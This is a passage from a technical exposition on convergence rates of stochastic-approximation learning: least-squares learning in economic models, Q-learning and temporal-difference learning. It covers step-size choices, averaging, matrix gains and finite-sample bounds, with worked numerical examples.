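Engineers had the general theorem by 1990, when Albert Benveniste, Michel Métivier and Pierre Priouret included it in their textbook *Adaptive Algorithms and Stochastic Approximations*, and economists then used it. In 1989 Marcet and Sargent could not yet say how their learners' errors spread out. They returned to the question in *Speed of convergence of recursive least squares learning with ARMA perceptions* (1992, published in a book in 1995), which studied rates of convergence analytically and by simulation.

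They found the rate on the slow side by simulation. Johansson (1994), a control engineer, proved in *Convergence Rate of Agents' Learning in Macroeconomic Models* that when 1 − b is between zero and one half, t^r times the error of a least-squares learner goes to zero for any r below 1 − b. The proof gives an upper bound on the error, and the random limit that Christopeit and Massmann later found shows that, for a single forecast, the error cannot shrink any faster.

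Johansson applied the theorem to a model of hyperinflation. The price level depends on the money supply and, with weight λ, on the price people expect next period. The money supply carries over a share ρ of its previous level, and people forecast prices by regressing them on the money supply. The feedback coefficient is λρ because expectations affect the price with weight λ but respond to today's money supply only to the extent that it predicts tomorrow's.

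If λ is 0.9, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the economy across the threshold from fast to slow convergence. Johansson's formula also implies that, as λ rises from 0 to 1, the asymptotic variance rises from 0.84 to 11.7 when ρ is 0.4, but falls from 0.84 to 0.24 when ρ is −0.4. Stronger expectations can therefore make learning harder or easier, depending on how the government issues money. Johansson considered such sensitivity unacceptable in an economic model. It may equally be a real property of economies in which people learn this way, and the theorem does not show which it is.

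### The threshold in Q-learning

For Q-learning, b is the discount factor γ, so the ordinary step size falls on the slow side whenever γ exceeds one half, or equivalently, whenever the effective horizon is longer than two periods. This is the case in almost every practical problem.

In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (1998), Szepesvári proved an upper bound on the error when the agent samples state-action pairs independently from a fixed distribution and each step size is one over the number of visits to that pair. The bound depends on the discount factor γ and on R, the frequency of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common. For γ above one half, the error is at most a constant times t^(−R(1−γ)) if R(1 − γ) is below one half, and at most a constant times √(log log t / t) otherwise. If γ = 0.9 and the most common pair is sampled ten times as often as the rarest, the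 bound shrinks only as t^(−0.01).

An upper bound doesn't rule out Q-learning doing better, but Devraj and Meyn limit how much better by showing that the mean squared error generally falls no faster than n^(−2(1−γ)) after n observations. The asymptotic covariance is infinite if the value of the next state is at all uncertain. In their analysis, the slowest eigenvalue with these step sizes is −(1 − γ) regardless of how often the agent visits each state-action pair, so the factor R probably reflects Szepesvári's method of proof more than the eventual speed. Dividing the step sizes by 1 − γ restores the 1/n rate.

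Some versions of Q-learning converge even more slowly because they use the step size 1/n, where n counts all observations instead of visits to one state-action pair. In a problem with 18 pairs, each estimate changes only about once every 18 observations, but its step size shrinks with every observation.

Devraj and Meyn (2017) tested such a problem. An agent moves around a graph with six nodes and earns 100 for choosing a move to one of them. A chosen move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent goes to a random neighbour. To pass the threshold for fast convergence, g has to exceed about 45 when the discount factor γ is 0.8 and about 900 when it is 0.99, which is close to 18/[2(1 − γ)]. With g = 1 and γ = 0.8, about 85% of the slowest component of the error would remain after a million observations. In the simulations, the estimates were still far from the true values after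 many millions of observations.

### How well the limit describes finite runs

A central limit theorem describes the errors only as the number of observations, n, goes to infinity, so Devraj and Meyn tested how soon the normal distribution becomes a good description. They ran each algorithm 1,000 times, multiplied the errors by √n and compared their histograms with the predicted normal curves. For relative Q-learning, which subtracts a baseline from the estimates, the fit was good after 1,000 observations and nearly perfect after 10,000. In the six-node problem, several other versions also matched their predicted variances well from about 10,000 observations, although some estimates fitted better than others.

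One of these versions used g = 70 with a discount factor of 0.8, and it matched only because the researchers capped every estimate at 1,000. Without the cap, more than half of the runs overshot a true value of about 500 by more than 10,000, even after a million observations. The step size is at least 1 for the first 70 observations, so early updates can magnify errors enormously, as they do in the market stall example. The problem can't be detected from the asymptotic variance, which is finite in this case. With a discount factor of 0.99, no value of g worked acceptably, with or without a cap. Devraj and Meyn also found that the theory often predicted finite runs poorly for methods that average the estimates over time.

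Their other test involved deciding when to cash in a financial asset. Earlier researchers had found a workable gain for this problem by trial and error, and Devraj and Meyn discovered that it only just satisfied the one-half condition. The asymptotic variances summed to about 15 times the minimum possible. Yet after two million observations, 395 of 1,000 runs had produced decision rules that earned less than 0.5 on average from an asset that started at 1. None of the runs with Devraj and Meyn's own matrix gains fell below 0.5. Doubling the original gain moved the eigenvalue well past the threshold, but 390 runs still fell below 0.5.

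## How should the step size be chosen?

Take one state with a discount factor of 0.9, rewards with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate that starts at 0. The true value is 10. Ryzhov and colleagues used this problem to test step-size rules. It also describes a market with b = 0.9 in which the first forecast is 10 below equilibrium. Write a for 1 − b, here 0.1, so that

new error = (1 − α_t a) × old error + α_t × noise.

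The table shows the results of this recursion for seven choices. The typical error is the root mean square error, which combines the remaining starting error with the error from noise. The last row uses the average of the estimates, excluding the first tenth.

| Step size | Updates until 1% of the starting error is left | Typical error after 10,000 updates | Typical error after 1,000,000 | What the learner must know |
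|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 5 × 10^19 | 3.8 | 2.4 | Nothing |
| 10/t | 1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | a |
| 10/(10 + t) | 990 | 0.10 | 0.010 | a |
| t^(−0.7) | 7,600 | 0.12 | 0.018 | Nothing |
| Constant 0.1 | 459 | 0.71 | 0.71 | How much noise is tolerable |
| Constant 0.01 | 4,603 | 0.22 | 0.22 | How much noise is tolerable |
| t^(−0.7), averaged | 20,000 | 0.26 | 0.011 | When to start averaging |

Only the 1/t step size fails badly. The other rules differ in how soon they become accurate, how accurate they eventually get, and how much they rely on a number the learner may not know.

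### Steps scaled to the horizon

The step size 10/t uses the best constant from the previous section, but during the first few updates it exceeds 1 and can magnify errors, as it did in the market stall example.

The step size 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) avoids this. With γ = 0.9 it equals 10/(10 + t), which starts just below 1 and approaches 10/t as t grows. The share of the starting error left after t updates is also 10/(10 + t), so forgetting 99% of it takes 990 updates instead of one. The long-run accuracy is the same. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* derives error bounds for Q-learning with a rescaled step of this kind. Devraj and Meyn conjecture that such a step allows sample-size guarantees of the usual form.

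Ryzhov and colleagues found the same numbers by trial and error. When they tuned the constant k in the step size k/(k + t), 10 worked best with a discount factor γ of 0.9, and 100 worked best with 0.99. Both values equal 1/(1 − γ). When they raised the variance of the rewards from 1 to 4, 10 was still a good choice, as one would expect, since the best constant depends on the feedback and not on the noise.

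### Constant steps

With a constant step size α, every update multiplies the starting error by the same factor, so after t updates the share left is

(1 − αa)^t.

This is geometric decay, far faster in the long run than any power of t. The price is noise that never dies out. If the variance of the error has settled at v, one more update must leave it unchanged:

v = (1 − αa)² v + α²σ².

Solving for v gives the variance floor,

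v = ασ² / [a(2 − αa)].

With a step size of α = 0.1, the variance floor is 0.50, which is a standard deviation of 0.71. The floor is roughly proportional to α and the forgetting time to 1/α, so halving the step size roughly halves the floor and doubles the forgetting time.

A constant step size can work reasonably well if the learner knows in advance how much accuracy is enough. A standard deviation of 0.1 requires α = 0.002, and the starting error then takes about 23,000 updates to fall to 1% of its original size. A step size of 10/t reaches the same standard deviation in 10,000 updates.

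A constant step size is hard to choose because the same value has to serve every estimate. Ryzhov and colleagues mention an inventory problem in which some spare parts stay on the shelf for a few days and others for hundreds of days. A small step works very poorly for the slow-moving parts, and a large one doesn't dampen the noise for the fast-moving ones.

### Steps that shrink more slowly than 1/t

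A step size of t^(−w), with w between 1/2 and 1, satisfies both of the classical convergence conditions, as 1/t does. But its running total grows like t^(1−w)/(1 − w) instead of log t, so the starting error shrinks roughly like

exp[−a t^(1−w)/(1 − w)].

Eventually, the noise at time t is about what a constant step of size α_t would produce. Its variance is close to α_t σ²/(2a), which falls like t^(−w). Raising w from near 1/2 toward 1 therefore makes the noise fall faster, but the learner takes longer to forget its starting point.

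The starting error becomes small only once a × t^(1−w) is large, which takes a number of updates proportional to (1/a)^(1/(1−w)). This number is a power of the effective horizon, whereas with 1/t steps it was exponential in the horizon. Even-Dar and Mansour proved that the same contrast holds for Q-learning in general. Their bound for t^(−w) steps has two parts, one growing like (1/[(1 − γ)⁴ε²])^(1/w), where ε is the accuracy required, and the other like (1/(1 − γ))^(1/(1−w)). The second part is the number of updates needed to shrink the starting error. Raising w shrinks the first part and enlarges the second, and at w = 0.8 both grow like the fifth power of the horizon.

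Polynomial growth can still be steep. In the one-state problem with w = 0.7, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the forgetting time from 7,600 updates to about 14 million. With 1/t steps, the same change increases the upper bound given earlier from 10^20 to 10^200.

Rawat ran the comparison on a small replacement problem, in which an owner decides when to replace a machine that is either good or worn. The true values of the two states under the best policy are 5.34 and 4.31, with a discount factor of 0.9. Rawat used TD learning to evaluate this policy from 20,000 simulated transitions, with 20 repetitions for each rule. Here n is the number of visits to the state being updated.

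| Step size | Sum of all steps taken | Final error | Classical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.1711 | Violated |
| 1/n | 19.5 | 1.7125 | Satisfied |
| 1/n^0.7 | 98.8 | 0.0450 | Satisfied |
| 1/n² | 3.3 | 4.0291 | Violated |

The constant step finished ten times closer to the true values than 1/n, even though 1/n provably converges and the constant step provably does not. The error under 1/n is about a third of the larger true value, close to what the one-state formula predicts for estimates that start at zero. Rawat concludes that practitioners have good reason to prefer the polynomial family. The experiment supports this for the budget and problem tested, but it includes only one polynomial step and one constant step.

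### Averaging the estimates

In Polyak-Ruppert averaging, which Boris Polyak and David Ruppert proposed independently around 1990, the learner runs the usual rule with steps large enough to forget its starting estimate quickly, but reports the average of its estimates instead of the latest one. Averaging reduces the noise that large steps leave in the individual estimates.

It is easiest to see why this works with a constant step. Call the error before an update e_old, the error after it e_new, and the noise in the target w. Rearranging the recursion gives

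e_old = w/a + (e_old − e_new)/(αa).

Now average both sides over T updates. The differences e_old − e_new telescope, because each update's new error is the next update's old one, and so

average error = (average noise)/a + (first error − last error)/(αaT).

The first term has variance σ²/(a²T), the lowest that any choice of g could achieve. The second shrinks like 1/T and soon becomes negligible beside the first. The learner never used a. The factor 1/a appears because the estimate, given time, responds to noise in that proportion, and averaging only cancels the fluctuations around the true value.

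In the one-state problem with a constant step of 0.1, the last of 10,000 estimates has a typical error of 0.71. Averaging the last 9,000 estimates reduces this to 0.105, compared with 0.10 for the best possible constant.

The argument also holds for steps of t^(−w) if w is below 1. At w = 1, the steps shrink so fast that the second term does not become negligible. Sakha and colleagues use steps of this form, capped at a maximum early on, and discard a burn-in period before they start averaging. They note that the resulting asymptotic covariance is the smallest that any step size can give, in every direction at once. They add that recent theory extends this result from independent noise to the correlated noise of a Markov chain.

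When a is small, averaging takes many updates to help. After 10,000 updates in the table, the averaged estimate is worse than the latest one, 0.26 against 0.12. The step has shrunk to 0.0016, so the estimate takes about 6,000 updates to adjust, and the average still includes many early estimates that depended heavily on the starting value. After a million updates, the averaged estimate is the better one. Averaging also leaves the factor 1/a² in the variance, so a long horizon still increases it.

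Old information fades faster with a constant step than with a shrinking one, but in TD learning along a single trajectory a constant step leaves a bias roughly proportional to its size, and averaging does not remove it. The derivation above assumed that the noise is unrelated to the current estimate. Along a trajectory, the recent observations that moved the estimate also help to determine the next state, so the estimate and the next target are related. *The case for and against fixed step-size* (2023) compares a constant step of 0.01 with one that falls like n^(−0.8), both with averaging, and the histograms for the constant step show the bias clearly. The problem is milder with independent samples. *Improved High-Probability Bounds for the Temporal Difference Learning Algorithm via Exponential Stability* (2023) analyses averaged TD learning with a constant step that users can set without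 measuring anything about the problem.

### A different step in each direction

In the market stall, the average of the two values needed a step size of about 10/t, and the difference between them needed about 1/(1.9t). A matrix gain can provide both. The best choice is to multiply every correction by −A^(−1) and use a step size of 1/t. Every pattern of error then has a correction strength of 1, and the asymptotic variances become 50 for the average and 0.55 for the difference, the lowest possible for each. Averaging the successive estimates achieves the same asymptotic variances without a matrix.

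Many economists use a matrix gain, recursive least squares, without calling it one. It divides each correction by R, the running average of the squared regressors. Suppose someone forecasts with two uncorrelated variables, one with a mean square of 1 and the other of 0.01. Without R, steps of 1/t would correct the second coefficient with a strength of only 0.01. Dividing by R raises that strength to 1, the same as for the first coefficient.

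This holds when beliefs have no effect on the outcome. When they do, the gap between target and estimate responds only 1 − b times as strongly to changes in the estimate, and R doesn't reflect this because it measures only the regressors. Recursive least squares therefore fixes slow convergence caused by badly scaled variables, but not slow convergence caused by feedback. Fixing that requires a matrix that includes how the target moves with the estimate, as in least-squares TD learning.

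Zap Q-learning, which Devraj and Meyn introduced in 2017, extends the idea to learners that also choose actions. It keeps a running estimate of A and multiplies each correction by minus the inverse of that estimate. The values are updated with a step size of 1/t, and the estimate of A with a larger one, such as t^(−0.85). The larger step is needed because A depends on which actions currently look best, and so changes as the values change. If the estimate of A keeps up with these changes, the values follow, on average, the path of Newton's method for solving equations, and the starting error falls like 1/t in every direction, whatever the discount factor.

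The memory and computation required grow quickly with the number of estimates. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 values to estimate, so the learner must store and repeatedly invert a matrix with 100 million entries. *Optimal Matrix Momentum Stochastic Approximation and Applications to Q-learning* (2018) proposes a less demanding substitute, which adds a matrix multiple of the previous step to the current one. The substitute's estimates stayed close to Zap's in all of the paper's experiments.

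Inversion is also risky early on, when the estimated matrix may be nearly singular and its inverse then turns a small gap into an enormous step. *Zap Q-Learning With Nonlinear Function Approximation* (2019) adds a small constant ε before inverting, and shows that the asymptotic covariance stays finite if ε is below the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA. The choice of ε therefore depends on the same unknown quantity that the matrix was supposed to deal with. In the one-state problem that eigenvalue is a² = 0.01, so a seemingly cautious ε = 0.1 would reduce the correction strength to 0.01/0.11, or 0.09, and the learner would be as slow as with 1/t.

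*Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) argues that the greatest benefit of the matrix gain is stability, more than speed, because the average path leads to the solution even for nonlinear approximations with which ordinary Q-learning may diverge. It also compares Zap with averaging and with a simpler version that uses a step size of 1/t for both the values and the matrix. No theory exists for this simpler version.

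### Rules that adjust themselves

Ryzhov and colleagues derived the best step for the one-state problem at each update, given everything up to that point. Let v be the variance of the current estimate and m the average gap between the target and the estimate. The step that minimises the expected squared distance between the new estimate and the average target is

α = [(1 − γ)v + m²] / [(1 − γ)²v + m² + σ²].

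The step is close to 1 when the gap is large relative to the noise. With no noise it is exactly 1, and the rule becomes value iteration. With γ = 0 the step becomes 1/t. For the rewards in the table above, the first four steps are 1, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.47, whereas an ordinary average would use 1, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25. Once m is negligible, the formula implies that v falls like σ²/[(1 − γ)²t] and α falls like 1/[(1 − γ)t], where 1/(1 − γ) is the best constant.

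In practice the mean and variance of the rewards are unknown, so the learner replaces them with running estimates. Ryzhov and colleagues tested this version on a random problem with 100 states and 10 actions in each. The tuned rule 10/(10 + t) did better early on, but the adaptive rule did better in the second half of the 10,000 iterations, by a wider margin when the discount factor was 0.99. The adaptive rule's one remaining parameter had little effect in the one-state tests. They also derived a version for problems with a fixed end date. In a 20-period example, the best step for the last decision period was 1/t, because no later estimate enters its target. The best steps were larger for earlier periods, because information from later periods takes time to reach their estimates. All of this assumes that the learner knows γ, so a forecaster who doesn't know b could not apply the formula.

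A more recent proposal deals with steps that are too large. Kim, Toulis and Laber (2025), in *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion*, use the new estimate of the current state's value in place of the old one when they compute the gap. The new estimate then appears on both sides of the equation, and solving for it gives the ordinary update with a smaller step,

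α / (1 + α‖φ‖²),

where φ is the list of features that describes the state. If each state has its own estimate, ‖φ‖² is 1 and the step is always below 1. Applied to 10/t, the formula gives 10/(10 + t), the rescaled step from earlier in this section.

On a random walk with 11 states, Kim and colleagues set the step to a constant times n^(−0.7). Standard TD learning worked well with a constant of 10. With 30, its estimates were off by orders of magnitude, and neither averaging nor capping them fixed this. Their error bounds for the implicit version hold for any constant when the step falls like n^(−a) with a between 1/2 and 1, although the proof requires a cap on the estimates. For steps that fall like 1/n, the bounds still require the constant to be large enough, so implicit updates protect against a constant that is too large but not against one that is too small.

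Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Parameter-Free Temporal Difference Learning*, aim to eliminate step-size tuning. They fix the number of updates T in advance and shrink the step exponentially from α_0 to α_0/T, so that at some point it passes through the right size for the problem. With independent samples, the latest estimate has a variance of order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, without averaging. The user does not need to know ω, the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which measures how much information the data provide about the direction they cover least. However, the bound scales as 1/ω², compared with 1/ω for methods that require ω as an input. Li and colleagues observe that other methods that do not require ω also have bounds that scale as 1/ω².

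A step-size schedule can achieve a good convergence rate without tuning and still learn slowly because of its constants. The theorem sets α_0 to (1 − γ)/8, which is 0.0125 in the one-state problem. With this schedule, about a quarter of the starting error remains after 10,000 updates, although the typical error falls to 0.019 after a million. When observations come from a single trajectory, the bound for the version that needs no knowledge of ω has the effect of the starting point shrinking as exp(−ω√T/ln³T). Since ω is at most 1, this factor is still above two thirds after a million updates.

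Another such schedule lowers the step linearly to zero. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* sets out to supply the theory for this schedule, after others had reported good results in practice. In the one-state problem, with an initial step of 0.1, the schedule gives typical errors of 0.21 after 10,000 updates and 0.067 after a million. These errors are much smaller than those from a constant step of 0.1, without extra computation, but the variance falls only like 1/√T, where T is the total number of updates. Both schedules require the user to decide in advance how long learning will last.

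### How slowness looks from inside a run

An estimate can look settled while it is still far from the true value. Here the true value is 10, but with steps of 1/t the average path is at 6.3 after 10,000 updates and 6.5 after 20,000. Over the last 1,000 of the first 10,000 updates, it rises by only 0.04. New noise hardly moves the estimate by then, so the curve is smooth as well as flat, and a rule that stops when the estimate changes by less than 1% in 1,000 updates would stop there. With a constant step of 0.1, the curve stays jagged but is centred on 10. Most people who saw only the plots and didn't know the true value would wrongly choose the 1/t estimate. Rawat warns more generally that reinforcement-learning algorithms can settle on poor policies without any diagnostic sign.

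The gap between target and estimate is more informative than the movement of the estimate, because with small steps the estimate barely moves even when a gap remains. Near update 10,000, the average gap is about 0.37, a tenth of the error. Averaged over 1,000 updates, it has a standard error of 0.03, so it is about twelve standard errors from zero. If the learner had converged, the average gap would be near zero. Someone who knows the discount factor γ can divide the average gap by 1 − γ to recover the 3.7 still missing from the estimate.

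With several states, the gaps have to be averaged separately for each state, because gaps of opposite sign cancel. The test also loses power as the horizon grows. Detecting an error of 0.1 here requires distinguishing an average gap of 0.01 from zero, and it takes about 40,000 observations for a gap that small to equal two standard errors. So when γ is close to 1, a small average gap is weak evidence that the error is small.

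Repeating the run helps only if the starting points differ. Runs that all start at 0 end up near 6.3 with a standard deviation of 0.56, but their agreement is not evidence that 6.3 is close to the true value. Runs that start at 20 end up near 13.7.

Independent runs can also show which side of the one-half threshold a rule is on. Devraj and Meyn compared scaled errors with normal curves, and the spread of these errors across runs is enough for this purpose, even when the true value is unknown. With 10/t the scaled standard deviation is 10 at every run length, but with 1/t it grows from 56 after 10,000 updates to 350 after a million.

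One can also compare successive doublings of a single run. The average estimate moves by 0.27 between 5,000 and 10,000 updates, and by 0.25 between 10,000 and 20,000. Moves that keep the same sign and barely shrink from one doubling to the next indicate a small exponent. In principle, one could use the ratio of the two moves to extrapolate to the limit, but with this much noise the result could be off by several units.

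The most direct test of whether an estimate has converged is to raise the step size for a while. Here, 500 updates with a constant step of 0.1 would move the estimate from 6.3 to about 10, give or take 0.7. If it had converged, it would instead fluctuate around 6.3 during those updates.

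## How many observations does temporal-difference learning need?

The one-state problem had a single feedback coefficient, equal to the discount factor. Most real problems have too many states for a learner to estimate each one separately. TD learning then approximates the value of a state by a weighted sum of its features, V(s) = φ(s)ᵀθ, and learns the weights θ:

θ ← θ + α_t × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] × φ(s).

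If the learner follows a fixed policy, the average change in the weights is α_t A(θ − θ*), where θ* is the resting point and

A = −average of φ(s)[φ(s) − γφ(s′)]ᵀ.

When no weighted sum of the features matches the true values, θ* gives only an approximation. Its error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that the features allow. More data cannot remove this approximation error, because the number of observations determines only how close the learner gets to θ*.

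### What weakens the average update

Learning is slow when A is nearly singular, meaning that the average update hardly corrects some pattern of error. Lee and Orabona (2026), in *A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)*, split the strength of the correction into two parts. Let e be an error in the weights and V_e(s) = φ(s)ᵀe the error it causes in the value of state s. Then

−eᵀAe = (1 − γ) × average of V_e(s)² + (γ/2) × average of [V_e(s′) − V_e(s)]².

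A long horizon makes the first part small. So do features that are rarely active or nearly collinear, because some errors in the weights then have little effect on the values. The second part is small when the state mixes slowly, meaning that it tends to stay the same, so V_e seldom changes from one period to the next.

The market stall example illustrates each effect. Slow days bring in 1 and busy days 3, the discount factor is 0.9, and the stallholder keeps a separate estimate for each kind of day. In the base case, both kinds are equally common and tomorrow's kind does not depend on today's, so the true values are 19 for slow days and 21 for busy days. The last column of the table uses the average path of the estimates with a constant step size of 0.1.

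| Case | Eigenvalues of −A | What is slowest to learn | Updates until 1% of that error is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.50 and 0.050 | Average of the two values | 920 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 0.50 and 0.005 | Average of the two values | 9,200 |
| One day in a hundred is busy | 0.109 and 0.009 | Value of a busy day | 5,100 |
| Overlapping features | 0.098 and 0.020 | Difference between the values | 2,300 |
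| Each kind of day persists | 0.095 and 0.050 | Average of the two values | 920 |
| Overlapping and persistent | 0.098 and 0.0038 | Difference between the values | 12,100 |

The overlapping features are (0.8, 0.6) for slow days and (0.6, 0.8) for busy ones. In the persistent cases, 95% of days are followed by a day of the same kind.

With separate estimates, persistence makes learning the difference between the values five times slower, but the average is still learned most slowly. An error shared by both values is the same every day, so the second part of the formula doesn't help correct it, however quickly the state mixes. Persistence slows learning more when the features overlap, because most of the correction to the difference between the values would otherwise come from that second part.

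### Bounds for finite runs

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that TD learning with linear features converges. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains that such results offer little guidance on how much data is needed, because they assume a fixed horizon and number of states as the sample grows, whereas both are enormous in many applications.

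*A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) gave the first sound bounds for finite runs along a single trajectory. Its proofs adapt those for stochastic gradient descent, because TD updates point towards θ* on average, even though they are not gradient steps on any fixed objective. With a constant step size of 1/√T over T updates, the mean squared error of the values falls like 1/√T, whatever the features are. With a step size proportional to 1/(ωt), where ω is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, the error falls like 1/T. However, this second bound grows as ω shrinks, and the learner has to know ω to set the step size.

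The slower rate need not depend on ω because it applies to errors in the values rather than in the weights. In the stall with overlapping features, ω is 0.02, so an error of length 1 in the weakest direction of the weights changes each value by only 0.14. A stallholder who never learned anything in that direction would still estimate each value to within 1.

Both bounds required the learner to pull the weights back whenever they left a ball of a chosen size. On a trajectory, both also grew roughly in proportion to the mixing time, the number of periods until the starting state has little effect on the current one. *MINT* (2026) uses a common definition, the number of periods until the total variation distance between the state's probabilities and their long-run values is at most a quarter. By this definition, the persistent stall has a mixing time of seven days.

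Later work removed these requirements one at a time. Kim and colleagues compared six earlier bounds for trajectory data and found that each needed an unknown property of the environment to set the step size, modify the algorithm or determine when the bound began to apply. Their own bound for implicit updates needs no such property, but it still requires the ball.

*A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) obtained the slower rate without the ball. Lee and Orabona then proved that a single step-size schedule, proportional to 1/(τ√t log t), achieves both rates with high probability, where τ is the mixing time. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the mean squared error of the averaged values is the smaller of

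τ / [(1 − γ)√T] and τ² / [(1 − γ)²ωT].

The learner needs the value of τ but not of ω. A version that needs neither has constants that grow doubly exponentially in τ.

The second expression is smaller once T exceeds (τ/[(1 − γ)ω])². For the stall with overlapping features, that threshold is 250,000 updates if τ is 1 and about 12 million if τ is 7, so the slower rate may be the relevant one for a long time.

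The constants in the proof are also very conservative. For 95% confidence, they require the first step size to be less than about 1/9,000, even when τ is 1. The first million step sizes then add up to only about 0.02. In the base case of the stall, the error in the average of the two values would by then have fallen by about 0.1% on the average path. The theorem establishes how the error scales, but its step sizes shouldn't be taken as recommendations.

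Kobeissi and Berthier (2026), in *Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation*, achieved a 1/T rate that does not depend on ω. Earlier researchers had thought this dependence generally unavoidable. The result applies to the average of all the estimates, with independent samples and a constant step size below 2(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)². Assuming independent samples is fairly realistic, since many programs store past experience and draw from it at random. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, drew from its last 500,000 games, so two consecutive samples rarely came from the same game.

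| Bound | Data | How the squared error falls | What the learner must know or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues, slower rate | Trajectory | 1/√T | Fix T in advance, keep weights in a ball |
| Bhandari and colleagues, faster rate | Trajectory | 1/T, worse for small ω | Know ω, keep weights in a ball |
| Lee and Orabona | Trajectory | Smaller of 1/√T and 1/(ωT) | Know the mixing time |
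| Kobeissi and Berthier | Independent | 1/T | Know the discount factor |

For the base case of the stall, with both estimates starting at 0 and half the largest permitted step size, Kobeissi and Berthier's bound guarantees a typical error below 1 after about 176,000 samples. The average path reaches that error after about 14,400. The bound is loose here because it must hold for every possible set of features. Kobeissi and Berthier also constructed a family of problems in which the true error is at least an eleventh of the bound, so no proof could improve the general bound by much. In that family, ω shrinks as the number of samples grows, whereas on a fixed problem the effect of the starting point eventually fades faster than the bound implies.

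A long horizon still requires many samples. The weights usually grow like 1/(1 − γ), so the part of the bound due to the starting point grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁴. Processing samples in batches of up to 1/(1 − γ) allows larger steps and divides the total error by roughly the batch size. The learner needs as many samples as before, but it can process each batch in parallel and finish sooner.

### Solving the equations directly

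Instead of moving towards θ* in small steps, a learner can estimate the equations that define it and solve them. Steven Bradtke and Andrew Barto introduced this method, least-squares TD, in 1996, and Justin Boyan later extended it to targets that look further ahead. After n observations the learner solves

[sum of φ(s_i)(φ(s_i) − γφ(s_{i+1}))ᵀ] θ = sum of φ(s_i) r_i.

Least-squares TD solves equations that contain no starting estimate, so there is no initial error to wear off. In the one-state problem, the solution is the average reward divided by 1 − γ, which is also the estimate that TD learning produces with step size 10/t when γ is 0.9. With a separate estimate for every state, least-squares TD gives the same values as a model-based learner that counts transitions, averages rewards and solves the Bellman equations.

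In the base case of the stall, sampling noise still gives the estimated average of the two values a standard deviation of about 9/√n, or 0.28 after 1,000 days. After the same 1,000 days, an ordinary TD learner that starts at 0 and uses a step size of one over the number of visits would still be about 10 too low.

Like Zap Q-learning, least-squares TD has to maintain a matrix, so each observation takes more computation to process than in ordinary TD. Bhandari and colleagues say this is why ordinary TD is much more widely used. The matrix is also singular at first. For example, a stallholder who has seen one slow day followed by a busy one has only one equation for two unknown values. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix makes the equations solvable, but it pulls the estimates towards zero, which brings back some of the influence of an arbitrary starting point.

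Duan and Wainwright (2022), in *Policy evaluation from a single path*, studied when correlated data increase the error of least-squares TD. They compared estimates from one long trajectory with estimates from independent pairs of successive states. When the method could represent the true values, the two kinds of data gave nearly the same error once the sample was large enough, even if the state mixed slowly. The trajectory gave larger errors when the method could not represent them, and these errors grew as mixing slowed.

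The persistent stall shows why. Suppose the stallholder uses one estimate for both kinds of day, and it settles at 20. On a slow day the target is too low by 1 on average, and since slow days come in long runs, so do these errors. After 10,000 days the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with 0.10 if the days were independent draws. With a separate estimate for each kind of day, the noise is uncorrelated, as it was for Q-learning, and the estimated average of the two values has a standard deviation of 0.21 whether the days come in runs or are independent. Bounds that multiply the error by the mixing time are therefore too pessimistic for learners whose features fit well.

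### Looking further ahead

A learner can also bootstrap less. An n-step target adds up the next n rewards before it uses an estimate:

r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1}r_{t+n−1} + γⁿV(s_{t+n}).

In the one-state problem, this lowers the feedback coefficient from γ to γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, seven steps reduce it to 0.48, just below the one-half threshold.

TD(λ) mixes targets of every length, giving the n-step target a weight of (1 − λ)λ^{n−1}. The learner can do this without waiting for later rewards by keeping an eligibility trace, a fading record of the features of recent states, and using each new gap between target and estimate to correct the values of all those states at once. For example, on a busy day that follows a slow one, the correction to the slow day's value is γλ times as large as the correction to the busy day's. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary TD learning, while λ = 1 removes bootstrapping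 and gives Monte Carlo evaluation, which averages the total discounted rewards that followed each state.

In the one-state problem the feedback coefficient becomes

b = γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ),

which is below one half when λ exceeds 2 − 1/γ. The table uses γ = 0.9, rewards with a variance of 1 and a step size of 1/t, and assumes that each update uses the complete mixed target.

| λ | Feedback coefficient | Starting error left after 10,000 updates | Variance of one target due to rewards |
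|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 37% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 16% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.4% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0 | None | 5.3 |

Most of the gain comes at high values of λ. With γ = 0.99, λ has to exceed 0.9899 to pass the threshold.

Each target becomes noisier as λ rises, but this does not always make the final estimate noisier. In the one-state problem, a learner that uses the best constant for its step size ends up with a variance of 100/t for every λ. The best constant is smaller for larger λ, which offsets the extra noise in the targets.

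With two states, bootstrapping has an advantage over Monte Carlo evaluation. The value of a slow day depends partly on what happens after a busy day, and a learner that bootstraps can estimate that part from every busy day it has observed. In the base case of the stall, replacing least-squares TD with Monte Carlo evaluation raises the asymptotic variance of the difference between the two values from 3.2 to 17, but leaves the asymptotic variance of their average at 81.

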